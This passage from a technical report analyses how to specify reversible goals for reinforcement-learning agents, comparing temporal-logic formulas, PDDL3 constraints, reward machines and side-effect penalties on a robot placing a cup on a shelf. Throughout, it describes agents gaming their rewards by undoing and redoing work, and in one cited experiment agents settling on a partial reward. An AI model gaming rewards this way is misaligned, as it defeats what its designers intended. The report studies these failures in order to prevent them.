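The robot also fails the formula if a customer takes the cup, but a weaker form of "until" can prevent this. The formula $g\,\mathsf{W}\,c$ requires $g$ to stay true until $c$ happens, or forever if $c$ never happens. If $c$ is "a customer has just taken the cup", the designer can write $\mathsf{F}g \wedge \mathsf{G}(g \rightarrow (g\,\mathsf{W}\,c))$. The robot then still passes if a customer removes the cup, but fails if it does so itself, as long as the checking program can tell who moved the cup.

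A dwell time of three steps is

$$\mathsf{F}(g \wedge \mathsf{X}g \wedge \mathsf{XX}g)$$

The designer can instead require $g$ at the last three steps by writing $\mathsf{F}(\mathsf{G}g \wedge \mathsf{XX}\,\text{true})$. On a finite trace, $\mathsf{XX}\,\text{true}$ holds only if at least two more steps follow. $\mathsf{FG}g$ is weak because $g$ holding at the last step alone is enough to satisfy it, and the added condition rules this out.

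For the gripper test, which needs at least three placements, a chain of "eventually" operators works:

$$\mathsf{F}(g \wedge \mathsf{F}(\neg g \wedge \mathsf{F}(g \wedge \mathsf{F}(\neg g \wedge \mathsf{F}g))))$$

LTLf can't express some requirements, such as that the number of steps be even. De Giacomo and Vardi propose a richer logic, LDLf, that can express this, and they show that reasoning in it is no harder than in LTLf in the worst case.

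Long dwell times make LTL formulas unwieldy. Yang and colleagues point out that "$a$ holds for 100 steps" needs 100 terms. Signal temporal logic (STL) avoids this by attaching a time interval to each operator. In STL, the three-step dwell time is

$$\mathsf{F}_{[0,7]}\,\mathsf{G}_{[0,2]}\,g$$

The robot must keep $g$ true for three consecutive steps, starting at one of the first eight steps (0 to 7 steps after the first). For a hundred steps, only the numbers change.

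STL can also measure how well a trace satisfies a formula. Suppose $g$ means that the cup's distance from the edge of the shelf is above zero. The score for a three-step period is the smallest distance in that period, and the score for the episode is the best score of any period. A cup that is never less than 4 centimeters from the edge scores higher than one that comes within 1 centimeter, although both pass. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites work on training agents with STL objectives and explains that many researchers use finite variants of LTL because the full language is difficult to learn.

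### Constraints from automated planning

People who write planning programs met the same problem and named the common requirements. The third version of PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, can constrain the whole course of a plan as well as its result. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, proposed strong constraints, which a plan must satisfy, and soft constraints, which affect only how good the plan is. In a reward, satisfying a strong constraint would be a condition for success, and violating a soft one would lead to a deduction.

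Four of the constraints bear directly on reversible goals:

| Constraint | Requirement | LTLf formula | HOLD | UNDO | CYCLE | LATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at end | $g$ is true at the last step | $\mathsf{F}(\text{last} \wedge g)$ | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| sometime | $g$ is true at some step | $\mathsf{F}g$ | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| at-most-once | $g$ is true during at most one unbroken period | $\mathsf{G}(g \rightarrow (g\,\mathsf{W}\,\mathsf{G}\neg g))$ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
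| hold-after 5 | $g$ is true at every step after step 5 | $\mathsf{XXXXX}\,\mathsf{G}g$ | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Together, "at end" and "at-most-once" mean "true from first achievement onward", which none of these constraints means alone. If $g$ is true during only one period and is true at the last step, that period must run to the end.

A designer should check the formulas in De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali's paper against the trajectories before copying them. The paper's formula for at-most-once is $\mathsf{G}(g \rightarrow (g\,\mathsf{W}\,\neg g))$. This is true of every trace, since $g$ always stays true until it stops being true, so CYCLE would satisfy it. The formula for hold-after requires $g$ at only one step after the given time, so a robot could satisfy it by putting the cup up briefly.

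Another trap is a goal without any operator. In PDDL3 it means "at end", but in LTL it refers to the first step.

PDDL3 also has an "always-within" constraint, which can require repairs by setting a deadline for responding to a condition. If the cup must be back within two steps whenever it is off the shelf, the formula is $\mathsf{G}(\neg g \rightarrow (\mathsf{X}g \vee \mathsf{XX}g))$. This is a useful replacement for recurrence on a finite trace because it limits the length of every gap. Like any reactive goal, it still lets the robot create the gaps itself, so CYCLE passes if the episode has nine steps.

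### Moving a formula between finite and endless traces

Much LTL software works with infinite traces, so a designer may want to treat an episode as the start of one. Whether this changes a formula's meaning depends on how the trace continues after the episode's last step.

De Giacomo and colleagues extend a finite trace with endless steps at which a statement called "end" is true and all other statements are false. They call a formula "insensitive to infiniteness" if this extension never changes whether a finite trace satisfies it. "Sometime" and "at-most-once" pass this test. $\mathsf{G}g$ fails because HOLD satisfies it over the ten steps of the episode, but $g$ is false at every added step. $\mathsf{GF}g$, $\mathsf{FG}g$ and $\mathsf{G}(g \rightarrow \mathsf{G}g)$ fail for the same reason.

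Existing LTL software can run this test automatically. De Giacomo and colleagues applied it to 18 standard patterns from DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, and all but one passed. This may explain why many researchers had treated the two kinds of trace as interchangeable. A formula that fails the test needs a translation. For example, $\mathsf{G}g$ becomes $\mathsf{G}(g \vee \text{end})$, which doesn't require $g$ to hold after the episode ends.

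Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, examine a different extension that repeats the last state forever. It preserves all the laws for rewriting LTL formulas, and it seems natural for a cup, which stays where the robot left it. De Giacomo and colleagues agree that it suits statements about states, while theirs suits statements about actions. But repeating the last state lets LATE pass the three-step dwell test, because the cup is on the shelf at step 10 and at every imaginary step after it. If the dwell time is meant to show that the cup doesn't fall, the designer shouldn't count those imaginary steps.

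A third approach starts from an endless run and looks at its beginnings. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, define a logic that applies LTLf formulas to prefixes, which are the finite traces one gets by stopping the run at some step. The designer chooses how many prefixes must satisfy the formula. If the formula is "$g$ is true at the last step", the four choices correspond to the four short LTL formulas:

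- some prefix: $\mathsf{F}g$
- every prefix: $\mathsf{G}g$
- infinitely many prefixes: $\mathsf{GF}g$
- all but finitely many prefixes: $\mathsf{FG}g$

The nine-step and ten-step versions of CYCLE are prefixes of the same endless run. Infinitely many of its prefixes end with the cup on the shelf and infinitely many end with it off, so the run satisfies recurrence but fails persistence, even though each check uses only a finite trace.

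The formula inside the quantifier has to refer to the end of the prefix. If the designer uses $\mathsf{F}g$ instead, even the endless version of UNDO passes "all but finitely many", because every prefix contains the one placement at step 1. This is double-counting again, with one achievement counted in every longer prefix. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) had to solve this problem in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* to produce the first translation from LTL to LTLf+. For recurrence, they count a prefix only if its last step completes the required pattern.

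LTLf+ can express everything LTL can, but software can mostly use automata for finite traces, which are much easier to simplify than automata for infinite traces. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies this approach to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of environments whose outcomes are partly random.

### Which formulas an agent can learn with a guarantee

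A formula can express exactly what the designer wants and still be a poor training objective. Yang and colleagues ask when an algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a limited amount of experience. Their standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). The designer chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the algorithm must learn a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The amount of experience may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on unknown details of the environment.

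They prove that an algorithm can give this guarantee for all environments if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps always determine whether it is true. For example, $g \wedge \mathsf{X}g$ is finitary because the first two steps determine whether it is true.

Persistence isn't finitary. However long the cup has been on the shelf, the robot may still take it down, and however long it has been off, the robot may still put it up for good. Recurrence isn't finitary for the same reason. Even $\mathsf{F}g$ and $\mathsf{G}g$ aren't finitary, because the robot can first place the cup, or first remove it, arbitrarily late.

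The proof uses pairs of environments that the agent may be unable to tell apart. In a version with the cup, there are two shelves, one secure and one loose, and the robot doesn't know which is which. At each step, a cup on the loose shelf has a small probability $p$ of falling and breaking. The robot satisfies $\mathsf{FG}g$ with certainty if it chooses the secure shelf, but the probability of satisfying it on the loose shelf is zero because the cup will eventually fall.

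Until the robot sees a cup fall, it can only guess. The probability of seeing no fall in $N$ steps is at least $(1-p)^N$, and a guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two environments. To keep the failure probability below $\delta$, the robot therefore needs

$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

This is the same bound that Yang and colleagues derive for their pairs. With $\delta = 0.1$, the robot needs at least 161 steps if $p$ is 1 in 100, 1,609 if it is 1 in 1,000, and about 1.6 million if it is 1 in a million. The designer doesn't know $p$, so no number of steps chosen in advance is enough.

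Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms in a small environment of this kind, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller $p$ was, the more experience the algorithms needed for a 90 percent chance of finding a nearly optimal policy. The theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, so an agent may still learn persistence without trouble in a particular one.

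The ten-step cup task avoids the problem because ten steps are enough to determine whether any formula is true. The designer can use $\mathsf{F}g \wedge \mathsf{G}(g \rightarrow \mathsf{G}g)$ and still have a guarantee. This requires a known time limit; it is not enough that every episode ends. Without a limit, an LTLf objective amounts to reaching a suitable state at some time, which is $\mathsf{F}g$ again. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, emphasize that even this objective has no PAC guarantee when the transition probabilities are completely unknown.

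### What discounted LTL gives up

Another way to regain the guarantee is to make the distant future matter less. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, give each temporal operator a discount factor $\lambda$ below 1. A formula then has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. For persistence, a period of $m$ steps with $g$ true that begins after a delay of $n$ steps is worth

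$$\lambda_1^n\,(1 - \lambda_2^m)$$

and the trace gets the value of its best period. The value of recurrence is 1 minus the value of persistence for $\neg g$. With both discount factors at 0.99, some endless runs have these values:

| Run | Persistence | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Place at step 1 and hold forever | 1 | 1 |
| Place at step 2 and hold forever | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Place at step 1, hold for 500 steps, remove for good | 0.993 | 0.993 |
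| Cycle forever | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Place at step 1, remove at step 2 for good | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Discounted LTL still separates cycling from holding. It also doesn't reward repetition, because only the best period counts toward persistence. But it no longer always ranks holding forever above holding for a long time. A robot that places the cup one step earlier but removes it after 500 steps scores higher than one that never removes it. Removing the cup then lowers the score by at most 0.007, so a small reward for something else could be enough to make the robot remove it.

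Giving up this difference also makes learning possible. If the loose shelf drops the cup only once in a million steps on average, the two shelves have almost the same value, and a robot that can't tell them apart loses very little.

Discounting also causes problems when different operators have different discount factors. The best policy may then need unlimited memory, and computing it is an open problem even when the environment is fully known. If all the factors are equal, limited memory is enough, and Alur and colleagues show how to turn the formula into a reward machine that gives ordinary discounted rewards.

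### Guarantees that depend on the environment

Two recent results keep the undiscounted formulas and weaken the guarantee instead. The algorithm by Palasamudram and colleagues works in stages. At stage $k$, it guesses that the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment is at least $1/2^k$. It sets the tolerance and the failure probability to $1/2^k$, simulates enough runs for these settings, and computes a policy.

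The guess is eventually low enough to be correct. Later, the tolerance becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail and every policy the algorithm produces from some stage on is optimal.

The result concerns reaching a goal state, but it also applies to keeping a goal true. Software can first find the states from which the robot can keep the cup up forever with certainty, and the robot then has to maximize its chance of reaching one of them. However, the decisive stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so nobody running the algorithm can tell whether it has reached that stage.

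Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, show how much experience recurrence requires if the designer does know something about the environment. Their algorithm can query a simulator for any state and action. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, each such pair needs

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where $p$ is a lower bound on certain nonzero transition probabilities and $B$ bounds the expected time before the agent settles into its long-run behavior. With $B = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second term is 10,000. A $p$ of 1 in 1,000 adds only 1,000 to this, but a $p$ of 1 in a million adds a million.

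Wagner and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the first term. This result also matters for persistence, because standard methods translate other LTL objectives into recurrence by adding memory to the state. A designer who has no bound on $p$ can instead require the robot to keep the cup up for 500 steps in a row within the first 1,000. That formula is finitary, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how rarely the shelf gives way.

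## Building reward machines that remember what was achieved

A formula such as $\mathsf{F}g \wedge \mathsf{G}(g \rightarrow \mathsf{G}g)$ describes a whole episode, but a learning algorithm works with a reward at every step. The program that issues these rewards has to track any earlier events that affect them. A reward machine tracks them with a small diagram of states and arrows, which the designer can inspect for loops that reward the agent for undoing its work.

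### Rewards that depend on the past

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that designers often want to reward behavior that extends over time, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action is often inadequate. A reward that also depends on earlier states is non-Markovian.

Suppose a robot should earn a reward of 1 the first time it places a cup on a shelf and 0 for placing it again. One robot waits for two steps, while another places the cup at step 1 and removes it at step 2. At step 3, both robots see an empty shelf with the same time left, and both place the cup. The first robot should earn 1 and the second should earn 0. No function of the current state, the action and the next state can assign both rewards, because all three are the same for both robots.

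The remedy is to add the missing information to the state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with two states. A statement $p$ is false in the start state and true in the other, where the agent can stay or go back. The agent earns a reward only the first time $p$ is true. Adding a bit that records whether $p$ has already been true turns the two states into four, and the reward then depends only on the current state. Only one of the four earns a reward, and the agent leaves it after one step whatever it does. From then on, staying and going back earn the same, just as HOLD and UNDO do.

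Bacchus and colleagues wrote such rewards as formulas about the past, using operators such as "previously" and "since", and gave an algorithm that adds the necessary memory automatically. A program can evaluate these formulas at every step without waiting for the episode to end. The table applies to the cup four rules from their list, as reported by Thiébaux and colleagues. Each rule gives a reward of 1 whenever its condition is true.

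| Condition for payment | HOLD | UNDO | CYCLE | LATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ is true now | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| $g$ is true now or has been true before | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| $g$ is true now for the first time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $g$ is true now and was false for the last $k$ steps, with $k = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The second rule gives UNDO ten rewards for a result that lasted one step. The last rule is meant to limit rewards to one every $k$ steps. It double-counts for any $k$, but a larger $k$ makes the cycle slower and leaves the shelf empty for longer, because the robot has to keep it empty for $k$ steps before it can be rewarded again. A rule about intervals makes more sense for the care robot that Thiébaux and colleagues describe, which should make sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

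### How a reward machine works

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a machine with these parts:

- a finite set of machine states, including a start state
- a set of events, such as "the cup is on the shelf", which a separate program called a labelling function detects at each step
- a transition rule, which chooses the next machine state from the current one and the events
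- a reward rule, which sets the reward for each transition
- terminal states, if there are any, at which the machine stops.

In a general reward machine, each machine state supplies a reward function over the environment's states and actions. A "simple" reward machine assigns just a number to each transition, which is enough for the cup example.

Their main example is a robot that has to deliver coffee to an office. The machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to a second state when the robot gets coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it receives a reward of 1 and the machine stops. If the robot steps on a decoration at any time, the machine stops and gives no reward. Reaching the office therefore earns 1 or nothing, depending on whether the robot picked up coffee earlier.

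To train an agent, the designer combines the machine with the environment into a product, where each state is a pair of an environment state and a machine state. The current pair and the action are enough to predict the next pair and the reward, so the product has the Markov property and ordinary learning algorithms work again. In Q-learning, for example, the only change is that the table of estimated returns needs an entry for each pair and action, rather than for each environment state and action.

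The agent can also use this memory. A fixed rule based only on the cup's position cannot produce UNDO, but a fixed rule can if the robot also observes whether it has been rewarded. Under this rule, the robot places the cup if it has not been rewarded, removes it if it has, and then waits. Adding memory to prevent double-counting therefore also makes it easier for the robot to undo its work once and stop.

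Because the designer wrote the machine, the learning algorithm can use it to learn more from each action. Suppose the robot puts the cup back on the shelf after the machine has already given its reward. The robot earns nothing, but the algorithm can work out that the same movement would have earned 1 before that reward was given, and learn from that too. After each action, Toro Icarte and colleagues add one such imagined experience for every machine state. They prove that Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

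Another of their methods trains a separate skill for each transition of the machine. It often learns quickly but can settle on a worse policy, because each skill is trained only to reach the next machine state as soon as possible. For example, the robot learns to use the nearest coffee machine even if using a more distant one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

### Four machines for the cup

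The table defines four machines. Each starts in the first state listed for it and, after every step, checks whether $g$ is true. Each entry gives the next machine state and the reward.

| Machine | Current state | If the cup is off the shelf | If the cup is on the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay once and stop | empty | empty, 0 | done (terminal), 1 |
| Pay and reset | empty | empty, 0 | full, 1 |
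| | full | empty, 0 | full, 0 |
| Pay and charge | empty | empty, 0 | full, 1 |
| | full | empty, −1 | full, 0 |
| Count to three | zero | zero, 0 | one, 0 |
| | one | zero, 0 | two, 0 |
| | two | zero, 0 | three, 1 |
| | three | zero, 0 | three, 0 |

"Pay and reset" and "pay and charge" differ only in the reward for removing the cup. Each machine's two states record only the cup's previous position, so a reward function that sees the environment state before and after each action could replace either machine. "Count to three" does need memory, because the cup's position doesn't show how long the cup has been there.

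The machines respond to CYCLE, which alternates between placing and removing the cup, as follows:

| Machine | States after steps 1 to 4 | Rewards at steps 1 to 4 | Total after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay once and stop | done from step 1 | 1, then nothing | 1 |
| Pay and reset | full, empty, full, empty | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 |
| Pay and charge | full, empty, full, empty | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |
| Count to three | one, zero, one, zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

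"Pay and reset" is the only machine that rewards CYCLE repeatedly. "Count to three" gives 1 to HOLD and 0 to UNDO and LATE, as the three-step dwell time requires. It has a flaw that none of these trajectories reveals, although it looks like the best of the four machines on them.

### Checking a machine for profitable loops

A reward machine has finitely many states, so a long episode must revisit some of them. We can always split the episode's sequence of machine transitions into loops and a remainder that visits no machine state twice. The reward from the remainder is bounded, so only the loops can make the total reward keep growing as the episode gets longer.

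The designer can therefore list the loops that visit no state twice (apart from returning to the start), keep those in which $g$ is false on at least one transition, and add up the rewards along each loop. A positive sum means the agent can earn more by going around again.

| Machine | Best-paid loop in which $g$ is false at some step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Pay once and stop | empty → empty | 0 |
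| Pay and reset | full → empty → full | 1 |
| Pay and charge | full → empty → full | 0 |
| Count to three | three → zero → one → two → three | 1 |

"Count to three" still double-counts. The robot can keep the cup up for three steps, take it down for one, and start again. In ten steps this earns 2, at steps 3 and 7, while HOLD earns 1, so the dwell time slows the cycle but doesn't remove the incentive to repeat it. The designer can fix this by subtracting 1 from the reward when the machine leaves the state "three", or by keeping the machine in that state whatever happens next.

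If the machine also gives a reward of $r$ for every step the cup is on the shelf, the designer should first subtract $r$ from each reward in the loop, because the robot could have received that much by waiting. If "pay and reset" gives a bonus of $b$ for a placement, the adjusted rewards in its two-step loop add up to $b - r$, the gain found earlier for a one-step interruption.

A positive sum around a loop is sometimes correct. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order as many times as possible. The agent's average return was 5.36, compared with 3 for the best trajectory in the data used to teach it the events. In another task, a simulated robot arm had to hold a red box in the air for as long as possible, and its average return was 1,538. The reward machine for that task also gives a positive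 reward around a loop, but the goal stays true throughout, so the check would exclude it.

The check uses only the machine, so it can flag loops that the environment makes impossible. For example, "pay and reset" is harmless if the robot cannot remove the cup. The check also does not detect an agent that undoes its work once and leaves it undone. To find that problem, the designer has to compare the total reward of episodes that end with $g$ true and episodes that end with $g$ false.

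### What discounting changes in the check

Without discounting, the rewards around a loop have the same sum wherever the loop starts, but with discounting their order matters. Under "pay and charge" with $\gamma = 0.9$, a lap that starts with an empty shelf earns $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, but a lap that starts with the cup on the shelf earns $-1 + 0.9 = -0.1$.

The designer should compare the lap with waiting for the same number of steps, starting both where $g$ is true, because that is where the agent chooses between undoing the result and leaving it alone. For a two-step lap with a bonus and a per-step reward of $r$, the threshold for the bonus is again $1.11r$ with $\gamma = 0.9$.

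Software can do this for a larger machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues use value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, to calculate the best discounted return from each machine state if the agent could choose events freely. They use these values for potential-based shaping, but a designer can also use them to check which event is best in each state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, "pay and reset" has a value of 5.26 when empty and 4.74 when full, and the best choice when full is to remove the cup. For "pay and charge", the values are 1 and 0, and the best choice when full is to leave the cup there. "Count to three" has a value of 2.12 in the state "three", where removal is again the best choice. The calculation needs no training and would have immediately revealed the flaw in the dwell-time machine.

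### When the machine stops but the world goes on

"Pay once and stop" passes the loop check because no transition leaves its terminal state. But in the product that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, the environment continues as before once the machine reaches a terminal state, and every later reward is zero. The robot therefore gets the same reward whether it leaves the cup on the shelf, removes it or keeps moving it.

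In practice, their Q-learning algorithm ends the training episode at that point. If someone later lets the trained robot keep running, its behavior depends on how it generalizes to a situation it never trained on.

A robot that is indifferent to keeping a result can also gain a reason to undo it. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, let several machines run in parallel and take a weighted sum of their rewards. Suppose a second machine rewards the robot for every cup it washes. If the first machine has stopped and the episode continues, the robot gains by taking the cup down and washing it again. A designer who wants the cup to stay should replace the terminal state with a non-terminal one that penalizes removing the cup, and end the episode only when the result no longer matters.

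### Endless tasks and accepting states

Some tasks have no last step at which to judge success. The standard tool for them is an automaton, which reads an endless run and has some states marked as accepting, but gives no rewards itself. Under the Büchi condition, the run succeeds if it visits accepting states infinitely often. An agent can't wait forever for its reward, so researchers give it a small reward for each visit.

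*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses an earlier scheme that gives a reward of $r$ in accepting states and no reward elsewhere. The scheme discounts future rewards by a factor of $1 - r$ in accepting states and $1 - r^2$ in the others, so time spent elsewhere reduces the agent's return very little. An agent that stays in accepting states forever has a return of 1.

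Whether this rewards cycling depends on what the accepting states mean. The table gives the returns for three automata with $r = 0.01$, for a robot that places the cup at step 1:

| The automaton is in an accepting state when | Hold forever | Cycle forever |
|---|---|---|
| the cup is on the shelf | 1 | 0.990 |
| the robot has just placed the cup | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| the robot has committed to leaving the cup up and has kept to this | 1 | 0.01 |

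The first automaton represents recurrence, which cycling satisfies. Its return for cycling approaches 1 as $r$ gets smaller, so the incentive to leave the cup alone nearly disappears. The second represents repeated placement and would suit an endless version of the gripper test. If the cup should stay on the shelf, using the second automaton would again double-count placements.

The third automaton represents persistence. The past alone doesn't determine whether the cup will stay up for good, so the agent gets an extra action to declare that the cup will stay from now on. If the robot removes the cup after that, the automaton moves to a failed state and never gives reward again. The loop check gives the same answers, because only the first two automata have an accepting state on a loop in which $g$ is false at some step.

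Using different discount factors matters a lot. Bozkurt and colleagues used 0.99 for both in their experiments, for simplicity. With that setting and $r = 0.01$, cycling would earn 0.503 under the first automaton, because the cup is on the shelf only half the time. This lower return might suit the cup task better, but it isn't what the recurrence formula requires.

### Adding deadlines

A rule like "count to three" needs a separate state for every step it counts, which becomes impractical for long periods. Bozkurt and colleagues instead build machines from signal temporal logic, with memory that includes clocks. One of their formulas requires the agent to reach a target region eventually and, from some time on, to return within one time unit whenever it leaves. Each departure starts a new clock. In their worked example, one late return permanently moves a tenth of the machine's total weight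 into a failed state, so the reward for each later step is at most 0.09 instead of 0.1.

They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot hand. In each, a position had to go above 3 and later below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version also required the position to return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps of each visit. In 400,000 training steps, agents with these machines learned to satisfy the easier version every time and the harder one nearly every time.

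Agents that instead received a history of 5, 50 or 500 observations, or used a neural network with its own memory, did much worse once the deadline was added. But those agents also trained on a different reward, a running score of how well they satisfied the formula, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the machine's memory from that of its rewards. Like the repair deadline in PDDL3, this deadline doesn't forbid undoing the achievement.

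Gómez Ruiz and colleagues keep an ordinary reward machine and use timed formulas only to define its events. In their version of the cart-pole task, the cart had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. The agent earned a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents learned to reach A and stay there, collecting 2 per step until the episode ended.

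The loop check flags this because the machine rewards staying in a state where the cart isn't in B. Staying near A isn't the best policy, since B gives five times the reward, but the agents had found a reliable reward and stopped exploring. An agent may therefore never find the right behavior even when the machine makes it optimal. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart has stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting somewhere between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some runs without the second machine stayed at about 800.

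### Rewards for partial satisfaction

A machine built from a true-or-false formula often gives no reward until the agent has nearly finished. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives each statement a value between 0 and 1, such as how close a pole is to upright. Its quantitative monitors store the highest value so far for "eventually" and the lowest for "always", and reward the agent according to how well it has satisfied the formula so far.

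A monitor for $\mathsf{F}g$ keeps giving reward after the robot has removed the cup, because the highest value of $g$ so far is still 1. UNDO therefore earns 10, the same as HOLD. A monitor for $\mathsf{FG}g$ gives a reward equal to the current value of $g$, because on a finite trace the formula depends only on the last step, and the monitor evaluates each step as if it were the last. This is the same as the ordinary reward for each step the cup spends on the shelf.

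Adalat and Belardinelli also let a violated safety formula cancel all later rewards. A designer could use $\mathsf{G}(g \rightarrow \mathsf{G}g)$ as such a formula, so that rewards stop at the first removal. The robot would then have no incentive to put the cup back after an accident.

They compared these monitors with true-or-false ones and hand-written rewards in twelve environments. The table shows how much of the task the agents completed in four of those environments. The results are averaged over all training episodes, so slow learning also lowers them.

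| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum (swing up and stay upright) | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Cart-pole (balance at a target position) | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Conveyor belt (save a vase) | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The quantitative values help a lot when they measure progress well, as with the acrobot. On the conveyor belt, both monitors did less than half as well as the hand-written reward. The agent has only four or five steps to save the vase, and the episode continues after the vase breaks, so the agent probably learns little from most of its early training.

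### What each kind of reward can express

Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a one-state machine can reproduce any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A machine with more states can also distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can describe. Temporal logic about the past covers a smaller class that excludes some kinds of counting. The table shows what this means for the cup when episodes have no fixed time limit and the environment state records only the cup's position.

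| What the reward depends on | Current state alone | Past temporal logic | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the cup is on the shelf | yes | yes | yes |
| Whether this is the first placement | no | yes | yes |
| Whether the cup has been up for three steps in a row | no | yes | yes |
| Whether the number of placements so far is even | no | no | yes |
| Whether the cup has spent as many steps on the shelf as off it | no | no | no |

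The last case requires a count that can grow without limit, and a finite machine eventually runs out of states. A finite machine is enough for a ten-step episode, because $g$ has only 1,024 possible sequences and the machine can distinguish them all. For most rewards in this report, the choice between formulas and machines therefore depends more on convenience than on expressive power.

Reward machines make it easy to set amounts, such as a penalty of 1 for removing the cup from the shelf, while a formula is only true or false until the designer attaches a reward to it. But formulas can be much shorter than machines. "The cup was on the shelf exactly ten steps ago" is a short formula, but a machine that tracks it needs 1,024 states to record whether the cup was on the shelf at each of the last ten steps. Checking that the cup has stayed on the shelf for ten steps in a row takes only 11 states,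 because the machine just keeps a count that resets whenever the cup is off the shelf.

Neither a formula nor a reward machine can use an event that the labelling function doesn't output. If the only event is "the cup is on the shelf", neither can distinguish a sale from a removal by the robot. With a second event, "a customer has just taken the cup", the designer can change "pay and charge" so that it doesn't subtract reward for a sale.

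## Combining the task reward with a penalty for side effects

A robot carrying a cup to a shelf may also knock over a vase or block a door, and a designer can't define a reward machine event for everything the robot might damage. Many researchers have therefore proposed a side-effect penalty, which deducts reward for changing the environment in general. But putting the cup on the shelf also changes the environment, so the penalty can encourage the robot to take the cup down again after it has received its reward.

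Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the combined reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is a deduction rather than a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and a large task reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking them, but the small gain from a shortcut that breaks a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

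*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* gives this compromise a theoretical basis. It considers an agent that starts with an imperfect reward and learns the true objective only later. That agent's best policy trades off its current reward against its ability to achieve a range of future tasks.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if only the agent changes anything, but otherwise the penalty also covers changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues test this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt and a hungry person eats it at the end. With two of their three measures of deviation, the agent takes the dish off the belt even though this doesn't help it reach its goal any faster, a behavior they call interference.

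A second baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop the person from eating it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still uses this comparison, setting the threshold between beneficial and detrimental performance at the expected reward of the do-nothing trajectory.

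With the third baseline, the penalty compares the state after the agent's latest action with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for that one step. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced this baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019) because a baseline of inaction since the start of the episode penalizes a single action again at every later step.

In the cup example nobody else moves the cup, so the first two baselines are the same: the cup is off the shelf. Suppose the robot pays 0.1 for each step after which the cup's position differs from the baseline. The returns, without discounting, are:

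| Baseline and task reward | HOLD | UNDO | CYCLE | LATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction since the start; 1 for the first placement | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Inaction since the start; 1 if the cup is up after step 10 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Inaction since the start; 0.3 per step on the shelf | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
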